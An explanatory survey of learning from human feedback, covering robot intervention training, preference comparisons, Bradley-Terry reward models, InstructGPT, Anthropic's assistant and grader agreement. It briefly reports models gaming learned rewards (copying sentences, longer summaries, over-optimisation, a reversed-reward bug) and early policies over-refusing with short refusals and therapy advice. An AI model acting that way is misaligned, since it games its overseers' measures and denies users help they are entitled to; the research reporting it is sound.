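People can often see that something is going wrong more easily than they can correct it. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid getting into that position.

RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) therefore gives the step just before a takeover a reward of −1 and every other step a reward of 0. The algorithm passes the penalty back to earlier decisions. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action that leads to the penalised step five steps later has a value of −0.59, so the car learns to slow down earlier. The algorithm also learns from the trainer's actions, which do not have to be good.

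Simulations show how much this matters when the expert is poor. In one task, a two-legged walker learned from an expert program that scored only about 20 on a scale where a good walker scores 100. HG-DAgger reached 12 and RLIF reached 103, but RLIF reached only 19 when the interventions came at random moments. The simulated expert walked badly but could judge very well when the learner was doing something wrong, and a real trainer may not combine poor skill with such good judgement.

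Luo and colleagues also tested the method with a person supervising a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole with 100 per cent success in 20 minutes, including resets and computing time. It learned to unfold a cloth with 95 per cent success in seven rounds of practice.

RLIF rewards a policy for avoiding takeovers by the trainer. This is the same as rewarding it for doing the task well only if the trainer steps in whenever the task goes badly, because the policy loses no reward for a bad habit that the trainer doesn't notice.

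### Robots that practise under supervision

HIL-SERL, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, combines takeovers with a reward for finishing the task. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the trainer's work. The trainer first operates the robot for about five minutes to collect examples of success and failure, and a program learns from these to recognise a finished task. The trainer then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. After that, the robot practises by itself, and the trainer takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or is about to do something it can't undo. The algorithm stores the takeovers with the demonstrations and draws half of each training batch from that store.

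The researchers trained other policies by imitation with HG-DAgger, using the same number of attempts and a similar number of takeovers. Four of the tasks show the range of results:

| Task | Training time | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, imitation | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
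| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

The training times include resets and computing, and a person supervised the robot during training. On several representative tasks, the intervention rate (the share of steps under human control) fell to 0 by the end, and takeovers became shorter. With HG-DAgger, the rate did not fall consistently. HIL-SERL was more reliable and also faster, because discounting makes an early reward worth more, whereas a robot that copies a person also copies the person's hesitation.

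The corrections were essential for some tasks. With 200 demonstrations and no takeovers, the success rate fell to 48 per cent for the memory card and 0 per cent for the dashboard. But a robot that flipped an object in a pan reached 100 per cent without any takeovers.

HIL-SERL trains a separate policy for each task. In late 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence applied a similar combination to a large general-purpose model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) call the method RECAP in *π∗0.6*. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure and take over from the robot in some attempts. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. The program labels an action "Advantage: positive" if it turns out sufficiently better than this network predicted, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The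 policy learns from all the recorded actions and their labels. When the robot works, the program always supplies the positive label, so the policy produces the better kind of action.

Training the robot to assemble cardboard boxes took two rounds, each with 600 attempts without human help and 360 with takeovers. If each attempt with takeovers lasted the ten minutes that the test allowed, those attempts required 60 hours of supervision per round. After two rounds the robot assembled twice as many boxes per hour and managed about 90 per cent of the folding and labelling within the time limit. On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failures.

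Takeovers were not always necessary. In one test the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, which it often got wrong. Two rounds of 600 attempts, with no takeovers or new demonstrations, raised its success rate to 97 per cent. Amin and colleagues concluded that corrections are good for fixing large mistakes and finding new solutions, but not for details such as speed, because taking over is disruptive and people do it inconsistently.

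### From one robot to a fleet

In 2026 several groups tried to get more learning from each hour of human help. In *Learning While Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy on 16 two-armed robots, using the robots' own attempts and occasional human takeovers. The policy averaged 95 per cent success on eight tasks, including making tea and cocktails, and typically needed a few hours of real-world practice.

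*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used takeovers only in an initial stage, when people trained the policies with demonstrations and corrections. Up to 96 robots then practised without either. When a robot failed, the program searched the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments and trained the policy more heavily on what the robots had done in them. Success at packing a phone rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent, and the final policies for five tasks succeeded in 93.3 to 99.2 per cent of tests on robots that had not supplied training data. People still had to mark every attempt as a success or a failure and reset the workspace. The method also depends on some robot having already succeeded from a similar position.

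Other systems automate part of the trainer's job. *UniIntervene* (2026) uses a program to decide when to step in. On five tasks with a real robot arm, it needed 57 per cent fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL, and its average success was 8.6 per cent higher. On these tasks, HIL-SERL therefore did not repeat its earlier 100 per cent success rate.

### Attention, late reactions and reliance on rescue

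The intervention rate leaves out most of the trainer's work, which is watching the robot. A person who watches for an hour and takes over for a minute has an intervention rate of under 2 per cent, but has worked for an hour. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a later version of the automatic system, also counts only the steps under human control, and it keeps a person available to override the robot for safety. The results from large fleets therefore matter more for labour costs than a falling intervention rate does. A person who marks an attempt afterwards does not have to be ready to take the controls throughout.

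People also tend to react late. For *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who had operated robots before supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, and they usually stepped in after progress had already stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. This is more of a problem for RECAP, which labels every human correction as good, than for RLIF, which needs the trainer to recognise trouble but not to act well.

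*BEE* (2026) deals with poor corrections by estimating how consistent they are in each direction of movement. If a person always corrects a robot's height in the same way but varies how far they move it sideways, the system holds the policy closely to the height corrections and leaves it freer to find its own sideways movement. It averaged 91.2 per cent success, compared with 57.5 and 42.1 per cent for two other methods with the same amount of practice.

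A trainer can also help too much. Suppose that a robot often drops a cable in an awkward place and the trainer finishes the task nine times out of ten. The recorded success rate from that position is then 90 per cent, even if the robot could hardly ever succeed alone, so the algorithm is unlikely to learn to avoid the position. Luo and colleagues warn HIL-SERL's users that repeated long rescues inflate the algorithm's estimates in this way and can make training unstable, especially early on. They found that robots improved faster when the trainer made specific corrections and otherwise let them explore. RLIF discourages reliance on rescue by penalising every takeover, even if the task ends well.

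Rescues can mislead researchers too. During HG-DAgger training in the HIL-SERL experiments, people often stepped in and made an attempt succeed. The recorded success rate included those attempts, so the policy's success rate without help was probably lower.

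## Comparisons and learned reward models, 2017 to 2022

A program can need thousands of hours of play to become good at an Atari game, and nobody can reward it for that long. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents with only a few hours of human judgement per training run. People judged less than 1 per cent of what the agent did, and a reward model scored the rest.

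### Choosing between two clips

TAMER had also fitted a model to a trainer's feedback, but its trainers gave praise and punishment for single actions. Here people compared two short video clips of the agent. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The policy acted in a game or simulation and used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to raise the total reward that the reward model predicted.
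2. The program picked pairs of clips from these attempts, each one to two seconds long, and a person chose the better clip in each pair. The person could also call a tie or skip the pair.
3. The reward model adjusted its predictions to fit the choices.

The graders were mostly contractors who did not know how the algorithm worked. They received instructions to pick the clip in which better things happened, along with a sentence or two about each task. For a one-legged hopping robot, "better" meant moving to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. They played each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. A typical choice took three to five seconds.

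The researchers tried the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and hid the real score from the agent. Each robot task needed 700 comparisons and each game 5,500, which took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. At the US minimum wage, five hours cost about $36, and the computing cost about $25.

On the robot tasks, the agents did nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. Results on the games were mixed. The agent for Qbert never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than a similar algorithm that learned from the game's score. An untrained agent hardly ever overtakes another car by chance, but the graders rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Each result with human graders came from a single training run, so luck may have affected it.

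The method was also useful for tasks that had no score. The researchers taught the hopping robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in under an hour. Writing a formula that rewards a good backflip would be hard, and so would demonstrating one with a one-legged robot, but anyone can see which of two attempts looks more like a backflip.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. The virtual dog experiment suggests one reason. A person whose standards have risen may score the same behaviour lower but still rank two clips in the same order.

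The timing of the comparisons mattered too. When simulated graders made all their comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless rallies. The reward model had seen only clips of an untrained player. As with DAgger, people had to keep judging the learner's current behavior.

### From choices to scores

Graders only say which output is better, but the policy update needs a number. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects the two. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a grader chooses A is:

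P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

For a video clip, r is the sum of the predicted rewards for all its steps. Only the gap between the two scores matters:

| Gap, r(A) − r(B) | Probability that the grader chooses A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Elo ratings in chess work the same way, and a gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

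Training adjusts the reward model to make the graders' actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a loss, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log P(chosen output beats the other)

Suppose the model currently scores A one point above B. The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if a grader chooses A and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if the grader chooses B. Choosing A widens the gap by an amount proportional to 0.27, and choosing B narrows it by an amount proportional to 0.73, so a surprising choice has more effect. If 73 out of 100 graders choose A, the effects cancel out (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73) and the gap stays at 1. The size of the gap therefore depends on how much graders disagree, and it would keep growing if everyone always chose A. Christiano and colleagues limited this growth by assuming that graders answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people make some mistakes even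 when the choice is obvious.

Adding 5 to every score would not change the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary, and developers usually shift the scores to a convenient average. With language models, graders compare answers to the same prompt, so their comparisons don't determine how a good poem should score relative to a good summary. The advantage largely removes this problem because it also compares answers to the same prompt.

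### The first experiments with language

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that continues a given text. They trained it to continue stories cheerfully or with vivid physical description, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts.

The graders were freelancers from Scale AI, a data vendor that recruits human trainers and sells their work to AI developers. Scale first taught the task to a small trusted group and collected questions that several of them answered the same way. It then mixed these questions into the other freelancers' work and dropped people who did badly on them. Graders picked the best of four outputs, so that they had to read each prompt only once for all four. In an earlier version, they rated outputs from 1 to 10, but the ratings drifted as they got used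 to the policy's changing output.

For the two story tasks, 5,000 choices were enough to train a model whose continuations graders preferred to the original model's 88 per cent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 per cent for description.

A model trained on 60,000 human choices between summaries mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the text. Graders preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 per cent for news, but they liked them less than summaries from a program that copied the first three sentences of every text. Graders had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check. The researchers concluded that the quality of the human data had limited their results.

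### The penalty for drifting

A reward model is most reliable for outputs like the ones that people have judged. The policy, however, moves towards whatever scores highest, which may be something that no grader has ever seen. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward, as earlier work on dialogue had done:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x.
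- π(y | x) and π₀(y | x) are the probabilities that the current policy and the starting model give to that answer.
- β sets the strength of the penalty.

The policy is trained to maximize the average R over the prompts and its own answers. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, so papers call this term a KL penalty.

If training makes every word of a 40-word summary twice as likely, the whole summary becomes 2⁴⁰ times as likely, and the natural logarithm of that is 27.7. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 1.39. To reach the same total as a summary whose probability has not changed, this one needs a score 1.39 higher. By the Bradley-Terry formula, graders would have to choose it four times out of five.

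The penalty keeps the policy close to text that the reward model can score reliably. It also preserves variety, because a policy that always gave the same high-scoring answer would have to move far from the starting model. In the story tasks, graders judged only style, and the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, a model being trained for cheerfulness produced "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

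A programming error showed that the penalty keeps text fluent even when the policy pursues the wrong goal. The error reversed the reward but still held the policy close to natural language. Graders had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write only that, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

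In theory, the best policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so they add up to one. If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one ends up about seven times as likely at β = 0.5 and nearly 500 million times as likely at β = 0.05. Ziegler and colleagues' policies were still well short of this optimum when training stopped.

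### Summaries from graders with more training

The next OpenAI project put much more effort into its graders. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues hired people through the freelancing site Upwork and two data vendors, Scale and Lionbridge. In paid training, candidates judged summaries that the researchers had already judged, and sometimes immediately saw an explanation of the researchers' choice. The researchers kept candidates who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They paid these graders by the hour, answered their questions in a chat room and on video calls, and dismissed the weakest during the project.

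The task also changed so that graders wrote down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the original Reddit post. This brought out ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. The researchers also collected comparisons in large batches, because Ziegler and colleagues had found it hard to check quality when the answers went straight into training.

The project collected 64,832 comparisons, which took thousands of hours. Graders preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original posters' own 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to copy people's summaries, the figure was 43 per cent.

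Some of the improvement came from the new models writing longer summaries. After the researchers corrected for length, graders still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter version about 65 per cent of the time. The researchers could not afford to collect an equally expensive set of high-quality demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show whether comparisons were the best use of the graders' time.

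Doubling the number of comparisons made the reward model only about 1.1 percentage points more accurate, while doubling the model's size added about 1.8 points. Training the policy too hard against the reward model eventually made the summaries worse.

### InstructGPT

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could do many tasks but often didn't do what the user asked. It had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet. When someone asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with three more writing assignments. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 to follow a wide range of requests and called the result InstructGPT.

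The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI as human trainers. In the screening test, candidates ranked answers and, because some prompts were sensitive, also flagged toxic, sexual, violent or political text. The researchers compared these rankings and flags with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The rough pass marks were 75 per cent agreement with the researchers and an average score of 6 for the replies. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American.

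Training had three stages:

1. Contractors wrote model answers, and GPT-3 learned to copy them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. The reward model learned from all of these pairs.
3. The policy answered about 31,000 further prompts and learned from the reward model's scores. Nobody graded these answers.

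The first version lost some of GPT-3's skill at reading comprehension and translation. The researchers recovered most of it by adding a third term to the objective:

average of [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ · average of log π(ordinary text)

The new term rewards the policy for continuing to predict text like GPT-3's original training data, and γ sets the term's weight. A stronger drift penalty did not work as well.

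Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. The figure was 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included extra examples to help it follow instructions. Contractors also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Those who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The reinforcement learning took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3.

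### Inventing the prompts

Before contractors could judge answers to instructions, somebody had to write the instructions. GPT-3's customers seldom did, because the model didn't respond well to them. They typed the beginning of a document or a list of examples and let GPT-3 continue it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore asked contractors for three kinds of prompt:

- For plain prompts, contractors made up any task they liked, as long as the tasks varied.
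- For few-shot prompts, they wrote an instruction with several worked examples, such as tweets labelled "positive" or "negative".
- For user-based prompts, they wrote tasks that matched the plans people had described when they applied for access to OpenAI's models. To protect the applicants' privacy, another contractor first turned these plans into vague descriptions.

These prompts trained the first InstructGPT model, which OpenAI offered to customers in early 2021. Customers could then give instructions, and their requests became the main source of prompts for later versions:

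| Training stage | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying model answers | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% |
| Training the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 100% |

The first row overstates how much the contractors wrote, because the researchers made several prompts from one instruction by combining it with different examples. The customers' prompts came from a test page where OpenAI warned users that it might train on what they typed. The researchers removed personal information and near-duplicates, and took at most about 200 prompts from each customer.

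Requests for new text, such as stories or advertisements, made up 45.6 per cent of the customers' requests, open questions 12.4 per cent, brainstorming 11.2 per cent and summaries only 4.2 per cent. Over 96 per cent of the data was in English. OpenAI had admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees' contacts, so these requests did not represent the general public.

### Conversations that help and conversations that attack

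At the AI company Anthropic, the same people wrote prompts and graded replies. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had people chat with a language model. At each turn the person wrote a message, saw two replies and chose one, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

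The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Roughly 20 of the Mechanical Turk workers had produced about 80 per cent of the early data. The researchers read samples of these workers' conversations and kept those who wrote well and varied their topics, expecting them to judge replies well too. Unlike OpenAI, they did not select workers by how often the workers agreed with the researchers. They mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

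For the helpfulness data, workers asked for advice, information or help with any task that involved text, and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to get the model to say something harmful, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, which is called red-teaming. In these conversations they chose the more harmful reply to find out how badly the model would behave, and the reward model learned to score the other reply higher.

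| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Starting model, showing the replies with the highest predicted reward (usually out of 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies after reinforcement learning, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

The weekly updates gave the reward model examples of better replies. In a test that used the same number of comparisons for both policies, workers clearly preferred the policy trained on a mixture of all three sources to the one trained only on the starting model's replies.

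Workers rated the final model as more helpful and less harmful than the starting model. They preferred its replies to those of professional writers about 57 per cent of the time, although Bai and colleagues warned that this might not hold for real tasks. The team used a very weak drift penalty (β = 0.001, compared with 0.02 for InstructGPT) and thought it might be unnecessary.

For the reinforcement learning stage, the researchers used 137,000 prompts that people had written in the conversations. They had a large language model write another 369,000, showing it about ten good human examples at a time. The policy learned about equally efficiently from both sets.

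### How prompts shape what a model learns

Common types of request affect the policy more often than rare ones. In InstructGPT's data, requests for new text outnumbered requests to extract information from a document by 24 to 1. The reward model had the same bias because graders judged answers to a similar mix of prompts.

Ouyang and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0, both public collections of language tasks. They compared each with a third version trained only on their own set of about 13,000 prompts and example answers. Graders preferred the FLAN version to the third version 29.8 per cent of the time, and the T0 version 26.8 per cent of the time. None of the three was trained with reinforcement learning, so it cannot explain the difference.

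The researchers attributed this to public collections favouring tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and factual questions. These tasks made up only about 18 per cent of what customers wanted, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. The test prompts came from customers of the same service, which gave an advantage to the model trained on that service's prompts, although those were the customers the model was supposed to help.

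Gaps in the training prompts can also cause mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that too few training prompts had contained false assumptions, so the model had rarely been trained to reject them.

Anthropic's red-teaming data led early policies to recommend therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. A short refusal was enough to score well on a harmful request, and it was easier to learn than a helpful answer. Workers always continued from the more harmful reply, so later turns contained few examples of a good response, such as explaining why a request is dangerous or talking the person out of it. The researchers partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They advised others to have workers choose the better reply even when attacking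 the model.

A reward model trained on only one of Anthropic's two sets of comparisons did much worse than chance on the other. A model trained on both sets did well on each, so a reward model could learn when to help and when to refuse, but only if people had written prompts of both types.

Models can also generalise beyond the prompts they were trained on. InstructGPT followed instructions in French and answered questions about computer code, although both were very rare in its training data. Stiennon and colleagues' model learned from Reddit posts, more than half of them about relationships, but summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries. General behaviours such as following instructions or summarising therefore seem to carry over to new subjects more easily than specific ones such as questioning a false assumption.

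### What remains in use in 2026

Developers still use comparisons and reward models for qualities that a program cannot check, such as tone or the usefulness of advice. Lambert's 2026 textbook still introduces reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula. For mathematics and code, verifiers have largely replaced comparisons and reward models. Developers who train with a verifier often leave out the drift penalty, because a program that checks the final answer remains reliable however much the policy's writing changes.

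Some developers also do without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the formula for the best policy under the drift penalty, but works backwards. If that policy multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/β), then r equals β · log(π/π₀) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. This term cancels out when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from another:

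P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β·[log(π(A | x)/π₀(A | x)) − log(π(B | x)/π₀(B | x))])

Developers can therefore adjust the policy directly to make the graders' choices more probable. In the original experiments, this worked at least as well as the older method for summaries and short dialogues, and it was much simpler. But the policy produces no new answers during this training, so it learns only from the answers already in the data, which may come from an older or weaker model.

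Language models have replaced people as graders for some comparisons. In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Anthropic still used human choices to teach helpfulness but took the harmlessness comparisons from a language model.

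## How far graders agree, 2020 to 2026

A reward model learns one score for each answer, but the graders who supply its training data often disagree about which of two answers is better. Developers can usually correct a grader's mistake by asking more people, but when graders want different things, this only shows how many prefer each answer.

### Measuring agreement

The agreement rate is how often two graders, working separately, give the same judgement. It makes graders look more reliable than they are when one judgement is much more common than the other. If two people checking answers for dangerous content each flagged 10 per cent at random, they would both pass 81 per cent of the answers and both flag 1 per cent, so they would agree on 82 per cent.

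Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the agreement rate and C is the agreement rate expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. The two careless checkers have a kappa of 0. If they flagged answers as often as before but agreed on 91 per cent of all answers, their kappa would be 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement in the same way among more than two graders.

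When graders choose between two answers in random order, C is about 50 per cent, so kappa is roughly 2A − 1. The early language projects reported these agreement rates:

| Project | Who judged | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2020 | Two graders | 72% |
| | Two researchers | 73% |
| | A grader and a researcher | 73–77% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Two graders who supplied training data | 72.6% |
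| | Two graders who supplied none | 77.3% |
| Helpful and harmless assistant, 2022 | A grader and a researcher | about 63% |

How often graders agree depends on the answers they compare as well as on the graders themselves. Stiennon and colleagues found about 65 per cent agreement when their weakest graders compared two summaries from the same policy, and about 85 per cent when their best graders compared a model's summary with a person's. Bai and colleagues did not select workers by agreement, which fits with the low figure for the helpful and harmless assistant, but their workers also judged open-ended conversations, which are harder to compare than summaries.

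Graders with more education and more time do not necessarily agree more often. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 5,651 comparisons between long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts from a pool of 16, all with at least a master's degree, judged each pair of reports, and the researchers encouraged them to spend 10 to 15 minutes on it. Two experts agreed 71.4 per cent of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428. Agreement was about 75 per cent for law and regulation (kappa 0.503) and about 67 per cent for the arts (kappa 0.348). The researchers had made the task hard on purpose by discarding weak reports and keeping the best two for each question.

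### What an agreement rate of 71.4 per cent can mean

Suppose that one report in every pair really is better, and that each expert identifies it with probability p. If the experts make their mistakes independently, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

A = p² + (1 − p)²

For A = 0.714, p is about 0.83. A majority of three experts is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

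p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.92

With five experts, the figure rises to about 96 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the pairs are equally hard and that the experts are equally good and share no bias. If long reports impress all three experts, they will agree on the longer report even when it is worse, and the agreement rate will go up.

It also assumes that there is a right answer. Two experts would also agree 71.4 per cent of the time if everyone agreed about 42.8 per cent of the pairs and tastes were evenly split over the other 57.2 per cent, because they would agree on all of the first group and half of the second. For an evenly split pair, the majority view of a panel of three depends only on who is on the panel.

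Three votes per pair are too few to show whether experts disagree because of independent mistakes or evenly split tastes. Both explanations predict that all three experts will agree on about 57 per cent of the pairs, and Lv and colleagues found 57.8 per cent. Five votes could distinguish them, because all five experts would agree on 39 per cent of the pairs if the cause were independent mistakes and on 46 per cent if it were evenly split tastes.

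Why the experts disagreed matters for judging models trained on their choices. Lv and colleagues trained a model to write a rubric for each question, and its rubrics gave the higher score to the experts' preferred report 65.7 per cent of the time. They describe 71.4 per cent as a practical upper limit for any model that learns from these choices. That is correct if tastes are evenly split over the disputed pairs. If the experts instead made independent mistakes, a perfect judge would match the majority's choice 92 per cent of the time, so the model could still improve a lot.

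For summaries, the evidence suggests that graders disagree mainly because they make mistakes, rather than because their tastes differ. On comparisons that several people had judged, Stiennon and colleagues found that a single grader agreed with the researchers 72 per cent of the time and a majority of three graders 77 per cent. The majority should reach about 78 per cent if graders and researchers make independent mistakes, but stay at 72 if tastes are evenly split. The researchers also agreed with each other about 95 per cent of the time on comparisons they had discussed, although discussion can persuade people as well as correct their mistakes. A short summary of a Reddit post has a narrower purpose than a research report, so this result may not apply to Lv and colleagues' experts.

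### Why graders disagree

Graders may disagree because one of them is careless or tired, sometimes because of time pressure. The instructions may not explain how to weigh accuracy against brevity, or a grader may not know enough to notice an error. The request may have several reasonable readings, and the graders, who usually didn't write it, have to guess which one the user meant. People may also understand everything and still want different answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates mistakes, which it calls label noise, from cases in which no single preference is correct.

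Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tried to find out how common these causes are. They examined two collections of comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people had judged most pairs. They counted a pair as divided if graders favoured different answers and at least one of them had a strong preference. This was true of 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of divided pairs and noted the likely causes, often more than one for the same pair:

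| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. Neither is wrong, and someone in a shop might want the short one.

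Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than graders' mistakes. Their method favours that conclusion, because they inferred the causes from the answers without asking the graders. The answers can't show whether a grader clicked without reading, so carelessness could not appear in the table. When the researchers labelled the same pairs separately, their agreement was only about 0.6 (kappa). Still, the results show that many disagreements concern matters such as length, which developers could settle with an instruction. Graders would then agree more because they would be applying the developers' taste.

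### Asking different people

Whether graders' preferences differ also depends on how developers choose the graders. Ouyang and colleagues divided InstructGPT's graders into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of those four groups' choices and 69.6 per cent of the fifth group's. The groups therefore had similar preferences, but OpenAI had screened these graders partly for agreement with its researchers.

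Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, looked for differences between graders. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and asked for some conversations about personal values or controversial subjects. Participants saw answers from up to four models and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines about what makes a good answer.

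Participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, but they disagreed widely about whether it should reflect their values. The models' ranking also depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and a small model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among Africans. Some of these shifts may be due to chance or to different topics of conversation, since rankings based on 100 randomly chosen people also varied a lot. But seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked almost identical questions about whether God exists, and their ratings still differed.

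Even the most popular model was the first choice only 45 per cent of the time when it appeared with three others, in a sample that roughly matched the US population. An average can also hide worse results for some groups. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 white Americans choose one model for everybody. Compared with letting a representative 100 choose, the population as a whole did at least as well, but non-white participants did worse.

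These figures probably overstate disagreement about everyday requests, because the study encouraged controversy. They may understate disagreement worldwide, because all the participants spoke English and did paid online work.

### What one reward learns from a divided group

A reward model gives each answer one score even when people want different things, so training has to combine their views. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the usual method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other answers.

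Under the Bradley-Terry formula, training stops changing an answer's score when the predicted number of comparisons it wins equals the actual number. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answer that wins most often gets the highest score.

Suppose that 60 per cent of graders rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
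|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most graders prefer A to both alternatives. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that Borda count favours answers that few people strongly object to, which can be bland. Many developers first replace the graders' votes on each pair with the majority's choice. After this apparent data cleaning, A wins both of its comparisons and gets the highest score instead of B.

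The result also depends on which answers the graders see. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40, so including C changes the winner even though nobody prefers it to B. This matters for language models because they often produce several versions of the same answer. A's supporters could also make A win by falsely saying that they preferred C to B, which would lower B's Borda count to 40 per cent.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. A real network scores all answers with the same parameters, so changing one score affects others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model with shared parameters can give the lower score to an answer that every grader prefers.

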